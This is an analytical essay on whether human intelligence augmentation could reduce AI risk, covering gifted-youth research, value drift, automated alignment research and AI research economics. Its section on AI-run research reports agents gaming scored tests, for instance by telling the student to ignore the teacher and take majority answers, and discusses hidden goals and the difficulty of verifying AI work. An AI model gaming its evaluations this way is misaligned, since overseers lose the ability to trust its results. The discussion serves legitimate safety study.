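Benson-Tilsen wants many people at that level, but a commenter on the overview thought one would probably be enough to put humanity on a good path. The commenter argued that somewhere above six standard deviations, people become able to study and retrain their own thinking, and each improvement makes the next one easier. Using Einstein as an example, the commenter guessed that he had reached general relativity about three times faster than the rest of physics would have, and that a Manhattan Project of ordinary physicists wouldn't have helped.

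Benson-Tilsen replied that even an extraordinary person has only one brain and can attend to roughly one thing at a time. Retraining one's own mind is hard, and the results are difficult to pass on. A lone genius might also prefer to work on something else, and Benson-Tilsen opposes coercion. He saw no reason to expect a sudden change around six standard deviations, and the commenter admitted that the idea came from a rough look at a few famous cases.

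Benson-Tilsen makes the stronger case in this exchange. A single person at that level would have no equal to check their work. If even the best thinkers judge their own ideas leniently, they need rivals who can follow the argument and want to find its flaws.

### Whether more intelligence means more discovery

The best evidence on very able people comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971 and aims to follow more than 5,000 gifted people, in five groups, for fifty years (*Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*). Researchers found most of them by giving the SAT, an American university entrance exam for students of about seventeen, to children of twelve or thirteen. An exam that is much too hard for most children can separate the exceptional from the very good. Benbow (2009) points out that the top 1% runs from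 an IQ of about 137 to over 200, more than a third of the whole range, and that ordinary tests don't distinguish between people within it.

Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, followed 1,586 of these children, all in the top 1%, for more than 25 years. The higher the children's maths scores by age 13, the larger the share who went on to hold a patent or publish a scientific paper. This held separately among people whose highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, so it wasn't just because high scorers stayed in education longer. According to Lubinski and Benbow (2021), similar results hold after allowing for the quality of the university.

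Lubinski and Benbow also compare the top and bottom quarters of the top 1%. The bottom quarter do much better than the general population, in which under 2% earn a doctorate and about 1% obtain a patent, and the top quarter do much better still. *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) tracked 1,975 people in the top 1% for twenty years and also reported positive results for doctorates, income, patents and tenure at leading universities.

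The highest-scoring sizeable group that researchers have studied consists of 286 boys and 94 girls whose scores put them in the top one in 10,000. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compared them with 586 graduate students from top-ranked American programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science. A little over half of the high scorers had earned a doctoral-level degree, counting medicine and law, and by their mid-thirties the two groups had equally exceptional careers. Universities had admitted the graduate students for their interest and record in science as well as their test scores, so a very high score at thirteen predicted career success about as well as all of those criteria combined.

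A study of Swedish pay does show a plateau. In 2023 the sociologists Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol matched the conscription test scores of about 59,000 men with their later earnings. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at around one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned just less than them.

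The Swedish and American findings conflict less than they appear to. The Swedish study measured how clever high earners are, while the American one measured how much clever children go on to achieve. If luck and connections decide who gets the very best-paid jobs, ability can level off among top earners even though more ability still improves everyone's chances. The Swedish study also measured pay, not scientific discoveries.

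Emanuel Jauk and colleagues studied something closer to discovery in 2013, when they tested about 300 people on thinking up original ideas. Originality rose with IQ only up to about 100 or 120, depending on how strict a measure they used. But they found no such limit for people's creative achievements. The review *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* likewise finds no point at which more aptitude stops mattering.

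The American results are imperfect evidence about general intelligence because a child's maths score partly reflects a leaning towards maths. In *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007) separated overall ability from this leaning in 2,409 members of the study, using the sum of the maths and verbal scores for ability and the difference between them for the leaning. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria*, which summarises this line of work, reports that overall ability correlates with achievement in general, such as income and education, while a leaning towards maths predicts patents and careers in science and engineering. Some of the link between maths scores and patents therefore reflects which field people chose, so augmentation that raised general intelligence wouldn't necessarily produce more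 scientists.

No study comes near seven standard deviations above average, which would be an IQ of 205. The one-in-10,000 group starts at about 156, so the target is 49 points higher, almost as far as that group is from an average person. If scores follow a bell curve, only about four of the group's 380 members would score above the one-in-a-million level. The Swedish test is even less useful for scores this high, because it sorts men into nine bands and the top band includes about 4% of them.

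The extrapolation also goes from one kind of work to another. Inventors usually find out whether their inventions work, and repeating an experiment may show that a scientific paper is wrong. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about alignment, researchers there must get the answer right without such feedback, and patents are poor evidence of that skill. Another 10 or 20 IQ points would probably make already gifted researchers more productive. It is a guess whether 50 would let them solve a problem that nobody can solve now.

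### Whether augmented people would keep human values

Anyone clever enough to align a superintelligence could probably also build one to serve their own ends. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humans come "pre-aligned". Augmented people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, and the smartest people alive today share other people's basic social motives. An AI trained to sound human is internally far less like a human. Augmented researchers would also need only enough extra intelligence to work out how to build an aligned AI, so they wouldn't have to stay sane while growing into minds millions of times larger.

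An augmented person would share the brain architecture of other humans, so they would be unlikely to want something no human has ever wanted. That similarity offers much less protection against cruelty or ambition, since tyrants throughout history have had the same architecture.

The argument also gets weaker as a method changes more of the brain. Benson-Tilsen thinks brain emulation is much more likely than other methods to cause value drift, in which a human-like mind ends up with distorted or alien values. The structures beneath the cortex, which have a lot to do with what a person wants, are more biologically varied than the cortex and therefore harder to model accurately. Engineers would fill the gaps in the model with whatever made the simulation run. The other methods he considers modify a working human brain.

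Genetic methods could still cause some drift, because many variants affect more than one trait. Suppose the genetic score for IQ has a correlation of just 0.1, positive or negative, with the genetic score for some part of temperament, such as how much a person cares about strangers. Hardly anyone would notice this in the ordinary population, but Benson-Tilsen's worked example raises the IQ score by ten standard deviations, which would move the temperament score by one standard deviation on average. A laboratory could hold temperament steady by selecting for it too, but it would need a good genetic score for that trait, and genetic scores for personality are much weaker than those for IQ.

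Nobody has tested any of this, because no one has yet raised a person's intelligence by anything like the required amount.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on more than brain architecture. They expect the remaining problems to be manageable if the people start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. They also call it reasonable to worry about a grab for power.

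Adult volunteers could meet the conditions about altruism and slow increases, but nobody yet has a method that works in adults. The germline route, which Benson-Tilsen considers the surest, meets these conditions poorly because a child receives the whole genetic gain at conception, before showing any altruism. An institution could address this by recruiting only the kindest augmented adults, and by watching one cohort grow up before anyone attempted a larger gain in the next. Each step would take about twenty years.

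### Having AI do the research instead

Many AI researchers would rather have AI systems solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares think the plan appeals to these researchers because they don't feel able to solve the problem themselves. Two studies from 2026, both involving Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how far AI systems can get on problems with a clear score.

The first was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model acts as teacher to a stronger one. It imitates the situation of people trying to supervise an AI smarter than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success as:

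performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the student achieves when it trains on correct answers. A result of 0 means that the student did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means that it reached the best possible score despite the teacher's mistakes.

Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23. They then gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each a different vague suggestion about where to start. The copies proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. After five days, or 800 hours of combined work, they scored 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

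The best method also did well on new problems, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The runner-up scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect their own set-up was the cause. They add that such methods tend to exploit quirks of the models and data the agents used to develop them.

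Some agents also gamed the test. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it told the student to pick that answer and ignore the teacher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers caught and disqualified such entries. It also says the result doesn't show that current models are general-purpose alignment scientists, because the problem was unusually easy to score.

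The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), was broader. It covered ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small model to reduce it. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions, and a method failed if it made the small model significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. The leading method for each fault also improved results on another test the agents didn't know about. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size.

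Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison, and it favored the agents. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas before submitting them, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so included some luck.

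A less publicised result may matter more for augmentation. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two sets did about equally well. Expert guidance already seems to add little on problems with a clear score, so augmented researchers would have to be useful on problems without one.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the model's score on that same audit, which covered only the ten known faults. The unfinished model had also already had some alignment training. Across the main experiments, the researchers caught cheating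 in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly re-running the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

### Who could check the answers

Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem the best human researchers can't would have to be smart enough to be dangerous. They add that nobody could check whether its solution was safe. The 2026 experiments don't resolve these objections, because in each one humans first decided what would count as success.

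Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, develop the point about checking in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They deliberately assume that the AI agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. Even then, someone has to decide how likely it is that the next, more capable system is secretly pursuing its own goals. No test measures this directly, because nobody can safely give the system a chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers have to weigh indirect evidence, and human judgement on such questions is systematically unreliable.

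Combining the evidence is difficult too. Suppose the risk initially seems to be 50%, and ten AI-written papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the risk falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong and the papers show nothing. The risk is then about 5%, fifty times higher, even though nobody has found a mistake in any of them.

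Human research also suffers from shared assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in AI research would be harder to catch. Training rewards an AI for work that human reviewers approve, so the errors that survive tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Some of its mistakes may be unlike any a human would make. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, and they can produce more papers than anyone has time to read carefully. The right argument about superintelligence might also be one that no present-day human can follow.

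They treat these as unsolved research problems and don't claim that the plan is bound to fail. Researchers could train AI on tasks that humans can check, and learn to predict when good performance carries over to tasks that humans can't check. They could also break a hard judgement into smaller ones that humans can make reliably. Anthropic suggests that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision might make it possible to train AI researchers on vaguer problems.

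Work by augmented human researchers would also be hard to check. Someone seven standard deviations above the mean in intelligence might produce a proof that nobody else could follow, and could be honestly wrong about it. Augmented people would have some advantages over AI, because their mistakes would be more familiar and nobody would have trained them on millions of examples to win a reviewer's approval. They would also differ from one another more than copies of one model do, although a first cohort with similar genomes, educated together, would be less independent than it looked.

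Augmented people could also work alongside AI researchers as the strict reviewers the alignment field lacks. Wen and colleagues think that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas to designing good ways to evaluate them, which is where better human judgement would help most. But AI systems are already running alignment experiments, and the first strongly augmented researchers are unlikely to start work before about 2060. Without a long pause in AI development, people of ordinary intelligence will have to decide how far to trust the AI systems' results.

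## Whether a smarter society would send fewer people into AI capabilities work

Branch B requires fewer gifted people to choose careers in capabilities research (premise B1), but it doesn't require anyone to solve alignment. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen gives four reasons to expect augmentation to have this effect. Abundance produced by human talent would leave society with less use for AGI. Gifted children would have more friends and better schools, so fewer would turn to solitary projects like AI. Smarter leaders of AI companies would see the danger sooner. And researchers would lose confidence if people clearly smarter than them told them to stop.

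Augmentation would also make gifted people more common, which makes B1 hard to satisfy. Even if a smaller share of them chose capabilities research, the number doing so could still rise. In the earlier example, a 15-point gain for 1% of newborns raised the number of people above 160 by about 42%, so the share choosing capabilities research would have to fall by 30% just to keep the number of gifted people in that work the same. With a 45-point gain, the share would have to fall by 98%.

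### Abundance instead of AGI

People who argue for building AGI usually cite benefits such as cures for diseases, longer lives and cheap energy. Benson-Tilsen answers that if millions of human geniuses were already producing these things, nobody would need to gamble on AGI to get them. People who wanted AGI for some other reason, such as profit, would also lose their best public justification.

But AGI's supporters promise speed as well as cures. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in a 2024 essay that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Someone with an incurable disease would still want AGI if it could bring a cure sooner, no matter how many geniuses were looking for one without it.

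It is also unclear how many researchers build AI to find cures. One critic of augmentation objected that people pursue AGI because they think they can build it and expect it to be cheaper and more capable than the smartest humans. Benson-Tilsen replied that he wasn't confident either way. He thinks the hope of cures matters most when someone proposes a worldwide ban, because companies can't object to that proposal by saying a rival would build AGI anyway. He would like somebody to study why people pursue AGI and what would make them stop, but he hasn't had time to do it himself.

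The available surveys ask about jobs in general, so they provide only indirect evidence. In CSET's *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, a 2019 survey by Georgetown University researchers, between 64% and 70% of people with American AI doctorates called each of four things extremely important in a job: room to grow, professional culture, technical challenges and control over their own research. US citizens were more likely than foreign graduates to consider social impact, and less likely to consider salary and immigration. If a smarter society cured cancer, people would have one less reason to work on AI, but the technical challenges would be as attractive as before.

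Many people would want to keep their jobs even in a world of plenty. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and found that a third of those with jobs valued the work for its own sake. The share was similar among rich and poor people, and among office and manual workers. Jacobs did not study AI researchers, but they seem unlikely to enjoy their work less than other people do.

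Benson-Tilsen notes that people have become healthier, freer and less warlike over the centuries, perhaps because industry made them richer. He expects a still richer society to turn away from AGI as part of the same trend. But people also built nuclear weapons during those centuries, and today the richest countries do most of the work on AGI. Abundance might make a ban easier to pass, because voters would have less to lose from one, but there is little reason to think it would change what researchers want to do.

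### Gifted children and solitary projects

Benson-Tilsen suspects that some gifted children later try to build AGI because they had such a bad time growing up. School stifles them and other children bully them. They notice that adults don't follow their own rules, so they stop trusting society and look for ways to upend it on their own. Even a happy child with no intellectual equals may get used to projects that one person can do without permission. AI is very exciting compared with other things a person can do alone, but less so compared with what a large group can do. He thinks that with enough equally clever friends, such children might prefer "doing science together rather than trying to build a scientist".

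He says a harmful upbringing could account for "4% or 40%" of cases. He makes clear that this is speculation, and the range is too wide to be a usable estimate. Nobody seems to have surveyed AGI researchers about their childhoods.

Research on gifted children in general only partly supports him. The psychologists Francis, Hawes and Abbott reviewed the better studies in 2016 and concluded that gifted children are typically better adjusted than their classmates, with fewer behavioural problems. But when Jean Sunde Peterson and Karen Ray questioned 432 gifted American pupils of about 14 in 2006, two thirds said they had been bullied at some point in school. The study had no comparison group, so gifted children may be bullied about as often as other children.

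People with extremely high IQs may get on less well with others. The American psychologist Leta Hollingworth studied twelve children with IQs above 180 in the early twentieth century. She thought that children with IQs between about 125 and 155 got on best with others, and that those far above this range were often isolated. Twelve children is a tiny sample, but strong augmentation would produce more children like them.

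Whether augmentation would give such children friends depends on how many people used it. In an ordinary school of 1,000, one or two pupils have IQs above 145. If 1% of children gained 45 points, about six would. That would help a child with an IQ of 150, but a child at 190 would still be about one in 70,000, and probably the only one in a fair-sized town.

Changing their schooling might not do much either. Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow followed members of the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth to age 50 and reported in 2021 that skipping ahead at school made no noticeable difference to their well-being.

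Even if Benson-Tilsen is right about lonely children, large-scale AI research is now done in groups. The leading companies employ thousands of people, and a sociable young genius might join one because so many other clever people work there. Benson-Tilsen's argument fits exploratory research better, since one person can do that alone. Better childhoods might therefore move some gifted people out of solitary AI research and into the big companies.

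### Founders who already feared AI

Hardly any leader of an AI company wants everyone to die, so Benson-Tilsen infers that leaders who understood the danger would stop, and that smarter people would understand it sooner. He compares this to the start of a pandemic, when someone who has played with exponential growth since the age of eight can see how fast the first thousand cases are multiplying and immediately know when to be afraid.

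Several founders of the leading AI companies feared AI from the start, which counts against this argument. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December he and Elon Musk, who had also warned about AI in public, launched OpenAI with several colleagues. Amodei had co-written an early agenda for technical safety research before he and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Altman later claimed that Yudkowsky, despite his warnings about AI, had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, partly by getting many of its builders interested in the subject.

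These founders thought somebody would build AGI whatever they did. Altman told Musk in a 2015 email that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Suppose a founder thinks a rival's AGI has a 20% chance of killing everyone and her own has a 10% chance. If the rival will certainly go ahead unless she finishes first, starting a company looks like a way to halve the risk. She only needs to believe that she is more careful than her competitors, and five competing founders can each believe that about themselves.

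Benson-Tilsen could reply that the founders underestimated the risk. They thought AGI might kill everyone, while he thinks it certainly would unless someone solved alignment first. A leader who shared that certainty would have no reason to race. But greater intelligence would produce that certainty only if he is right. If the true risk is 10%, a smarter founder would work that out and might still start the company.

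*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives him some support. It surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and found that those who knew least about ideas from safety research tended to worry least. One of these ideas is instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals would all pursue certain subgoals, such as protecting themselves. 63% of the experts had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that humans can always just turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest.

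These links are weak, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have a reason to learn the vocabulary. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed took part, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Field also measured knowledge, not intelligence. If researchers are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments, giving them a reading list would be much cheaper than raising a more intelligent generation.

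Concern doesn't necessarily lead people to leave AI research. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and people in industry agreed only a little less strongly than academics. Field also cites the largest survey of AI researchers, in which the research group AI Impacts polled people who had published at leading conferences. Roughly 40% of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

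### Warnings from cleverer people

A capabilities researcher can currently tell herself that people who warn about AI don't understand the technology as well as she does. Benson-Tilsen thinks this would be much harder if almost all of a very large group of people who were obviously smarter and better informed than her said that nobody should build AGI. He jokingly calls this "Proof by Intimidation". It could work even if companies recruited many mildly augmented people, as long as the most able were nearly unanimous.

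Biologists have responded to warnings of this kind. In 1974, eleven leading scientists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, and researchers around the world complied until they had agreed on safety rules the following year. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, which would be made of mirror images of life's usual molecules and might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror life and gave it up.

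Warnings about AI have achieved less. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, but no leading company paused. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Musk, who had registered a new AI company a couple of weeks earlier, also signed.

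One difference is that the biologists were mostly asking people to give up experiments with little money behind them. Another is that the top AI researchers disagree, so a researcher who wants to carry on can find an eminent scientist who agrees with her. Bengio shared his award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Field lists Bengio and Hinton among the people who think AI could endanger civilisation, while LeCun puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero.

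Field also tested warnings directly by having each participant read a short text, either a warning by Russell, one of two other warnings, or an ordinary news article about AI. None of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount, but only 87 people were left by that stage, about 22 per text, so Field could only have detected a fairly large effect. One passage by one expert is also much less intimidating than a large group of geniuses would be.

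Benson-Tilsen's mechanism could also work in reverse. If augmented people disagreed about AI as much as today's experts do, each company could hire a few of the optimists and point to them when anyone objected. A sceptical public would then have to contradict some of the cleverest people who had ever lived. The mechanism therefore depends on augmented people being nearly unanimous, which he expects because he thinks the danger is obvious to anyone smart enough.

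### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and early digital currency, doubts that intelligence helps people much in seeing the existential risk from AI. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he assumed that his IQ was 145 and estimated that about 11 million people were smarter than he was, yet almost none of them were trying to do anything about it. He named the mathematician Terence Tao as an example.

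Dai wrote that one can no longer say these people have never thought about AI, as one could ten years earlier. He concluded that strategic competence, meaning good judgement about which problems matter and what to do about them, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, augmentation would do little about humanity's main weakness, and it could easily make things worse by creating more and harder strategic problems.

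Another reader objected that the world average is below 100, and an average of 90 cuts the count to about one million. Dai had got his figure from an AI model, and he then had it use separate averages for different regions. This gave 7.5 million, including 6.1 million in East Asia. According to two other models, his average for China was too high, and lowering it reduced the total to about 6 to 7 million. That may still be too high, since the reader had warned that published Chinese scores may come mainly from Shanghai and Beijing.

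His objection doesn't depend much on how many people have IQs above 145. In 2025 Stephen McAleese, who writes about AI safety, estimated that about 1,100 people worked full time in the field. Even if only a million people are above 145, and they include all 1,100, 99.9% of the million are doing something else.

That doesn't show that intelligence and strategic judgement are unrelated, though, because almost nobody at any level of ability works on AI safety. Suppose that 200 of the 1,100 have IQs above 145. Then one in 5,000 of the million most intelligent people works on AI safety, against about one in nine million of everyone else. The qualifications the jobs require explain some of that gap, but the rest could still reflect a strong link between intelligence and judgement. Dai's figures do show that even a strong link would achieve little. At a rate of one in 5,000, raising 5,000 more people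 above 145 would produce one more safety researcher.

Dai's objection also weakens some of Benson-Tilsen's four mechanisms more than others. Tao doesn't work on AI risk, but he doesn't run an AI company either, and the same is true of almost everyone with an IQ above 145. Abundance and happier childhoods could keep gifted people out of capabilities research even if they never think about AI risk. The other two mechanisms, smarter leaders and intimidating warnings, require people to see the danger and act on it, and Dai's evidence counts against both.

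Benson-Tilsen replied that strategic competence, like deep philosophy, empathy and organising large groups of people, is a rare ability that takes high intelligence plus other traits that nobody has identified. Someone who has those traits can do much more with a higher IQ. Intelligence can also make up for missing traits, but only inefficiently and with the help of good ideas from other people. He concluded that augmentation would still be very valuable, and that good parenting and a healthy intellectual culture would matter a great deal too.

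This reply is plausible, but it supports branch A more than branch B. Suppose one person in a thousand has the unknown traits, regardless of IQ. A million people with IQs above 145 would include a thousand good strategists, and fifty million would include fifty thousand. That might greatly help alignment research. But the number of people without those traits would also grow fiftyfold, and they are the ones who might join an AI company without seeing anything wrong with it.

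Dai has suggested some possible missing traits. In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*, he reports a university entrance score equivalent to an IQ of about 135, though he suspects his IQ is higher. As a student he worried about AI taking over, but he went into cryptography because he assumed that plenty of smarter and harder-working people would deal with the problem. He now thinks he was right early about several things because he distrusted his own ideas and had no employer to please. He learned that distrust from cryptography, where other researchers quickly find the flaws in a bad design. He argues that overconfidence and institutional pressure can delay important ideas by years or decades, even among much more intelligent people, so augmentation may not be enough unless someone also reduces these distortions.

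This is one man's account of his own success, which he admits may have been luck. He is not hostile to augmentation, since he counts both stopping AI development and raising human intelligence among the ideas he held almost alone for years.

### Pay, status and interesting problems

Working at a large AI company offers almost the opposite of the independence that Dai thinks protected him. The pay is extremely high, and employees have a strong incentive to believe that their work is safe. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) put labour at 29% to 49% of the total costs of companies training the most advanced models. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, although he added that none of his best people had accepted. IT Brew's *What top AI talent wants* (2025) lists more ordinary motives, such as competitive pay, job security and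 work–life balance, among the things that AI professionals consider very important.

The organisations best placed to restrain AI have less to offer graduates than AI companies do. In the 2019 survey, CSET found that 68% of AI PhD graduates would consider working for a large company and only 31% would consider government. The researchers told Federal News Network that these graduates were least likely to consider government and nonprofit jobs, and that government was particularly unappealing on salary, colleagues and research challenges. Safety research has since become a paid career inside AI companies too, so a gifted graduate no longer has to give up a good salary to do it. But regulators and campaigns for a ban still can't match the companies' pay.

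In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen describes how these incentives might work on augmented people. AI companies would probably recruit them more skilfully than anyone else would. Exploratory research would also attract them, because very bright people often like technical puzzles they can tackle alone. Society does little to reward work whose only benefit is a safer world decades from now. When people see others getting rich by ignoring the long term, they also have less reason to expect their own sacrifice to achieve anything. He notes that researchers keep joining the big companies despite years of public warnings, and that augmented children would grow up with the same warnings and the same offers.

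The intellectual appeal of capabilities research may be harder for other work to match than the pay. When Bostrom asked Hinton in 2015 why he continued AI research despite expecting governments to use it to terrorise people, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". He left Google and began to warn the public only eight years later, at 75, after the research had succeeded. One commenter on Dai's essay, who works on germline engineering, had the same worry about the first children with IQs above 160. Three out of four might understand the danger, but the fourth might go to OpenAI or Anthropic because capabilities research was more exciting.

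Abundance might weaken the financial motive for capabilities work, since a rich person gains less from another million dollars. It would not weaken the status motive, because only a few people can be the ones who built the first AGI, however wealthy a society becomes.

The timing also favours the AI companies. Abundance and intimidating warnings would both require large numbers of augmented adults, but companies could recruit augmented people as soon as the first ones graduate. B1 is therefore more likely false than true for the first generation. Later generations might choose differently, but by then the first recruits might already have helped to build AGI.

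## Whether fewer capabilities researchers would slow AI

Under premise B2, if augmentation did lead fewer gifted people to choose capabilities research, the risk would fall, mainly because AI progress would slow. But a smaller workforce slows AI only if progress depends on having enough researchers, and not just on computing power, money or data. The missing researchers must also be hard to replace with equally good ones.

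### Ten percent fewer people

Economists often model research with a formula like this:

rate of progress ∝ (research labour)^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if λ is 0, doubling it has no effect. λ is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. With λ at 0.5, losing 10% of researchers cuts the rate to 0.9^0.5, or about 95% of what it was, so ten years of progress would take about 10.5 years.

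| λ | Time for ten years of progress, 10% fewer researchers | Same, if replacements fill half the gap | Share of researchers who must go to turn ten years into twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 years | 10.0 years | No loss would do it |
| 0.25 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 10.8 | 10.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 11.1 | 10.5 | 50% |

These figures assume that the workforce would otherwise stay the same size, but it has been growing very fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at the leading AI companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. At that pace, a workforce that is always 10% smaller than it would have been is only five to eight weeks behind. The value of λ hardly affects this delay unless it is close to zero. Such growth can't last ten years, since tripling every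 year would multiply the workforce by 59,000. The real delay is therefore probably between a few weeks and the figures in the table.

### Who would fill the gap

If fewer people wanted capabilities jobs, companies would raise pay and attract people from other work. In the textbook labour-market model, this replaces half of the missing workers when employers and workers respond equally strongly to pay. The same amount of research would be lost if companies filled every vacancy with people who were half as productive.

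Higher pay can attract another competent engineer but can't increase the number of people with exceptional ability. Sam Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Offers that large suggest that companies don't expect the next applicant to be as good. Some of the money may have been meant to weaken a rival, however, so the bonuses aren't a reliable measure of what each person would contribute.

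Branch B is about gifted people, so a headcount may understate the loss. Suppose the 10% who stay away would have done 30% of the work. With λ at 0.5 and no replacements, ten years of progress would take about twelve. This is the most favourable case for B2, and it depends on a small group being much more productive than everyone else.

### People or computing power

A company that loses researchers might be able to compensate by buying more chips and testing many ideas instead of thinking hard about a few. But if every experiment needs somebody to design it and interpret the results, the extra chips would sit idle. Economists call the ease of replacing one input with another the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Companies can replace one input with the other fairly easily when σ is above 1, but when it is 0 they need both in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.

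Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies' mix of researchers and computing power changed with the relative price of the two. One version of their model gave a σ of 2.58, which would mean that computing power easily replaces researchers. The other gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ near zero would mean that computing power hardly replaces researchers.

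One version measures computing power in chips, which became much cheaper relative to salaries. Companies used far more computing power per employee, which looks like replacing people with chips. The other version measures it in experiments at close to full scale. Because the leading models grew, such an experiment needed more computing power each year, and its cost rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which suggests that they couldn't use people instead.

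Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and their staff counts didn't separate researchers from other employees. They also had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs. A wrong ratio would have little effect on the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

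Even a σ of zero wouldn't show that losing researchers slows progress, because the effect depends on which input is scarce. If there are more drivers than cars, a few drivers can leave without taking a car off the road. Whitfill and two other colleagues model the extreme case in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). In their main model, algorithmic progress depends only on computing power for experiments, so λ is zero for people. They chose this assumption because it is plausible and keeps the model simple, and they relax it in an appendix.

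AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* also thought that the need to run experiments would hold progress back. They guessed that abundant AI labour might make progress only 2 to 20 times faster, and they stressed their uncertainty.

Losing labour can slow progress even if there is a limit to how much adding labour can speed it up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a formula in which unlimited AI labour, with computing power fixed, speeds up progress by at most about 30 times. That cap implies roughly equal weights on labour and computing power, so losing 10% of labour slows progress by about 5%, the same as when λ is 0.5. In the same formula, losing all labour stops progress.

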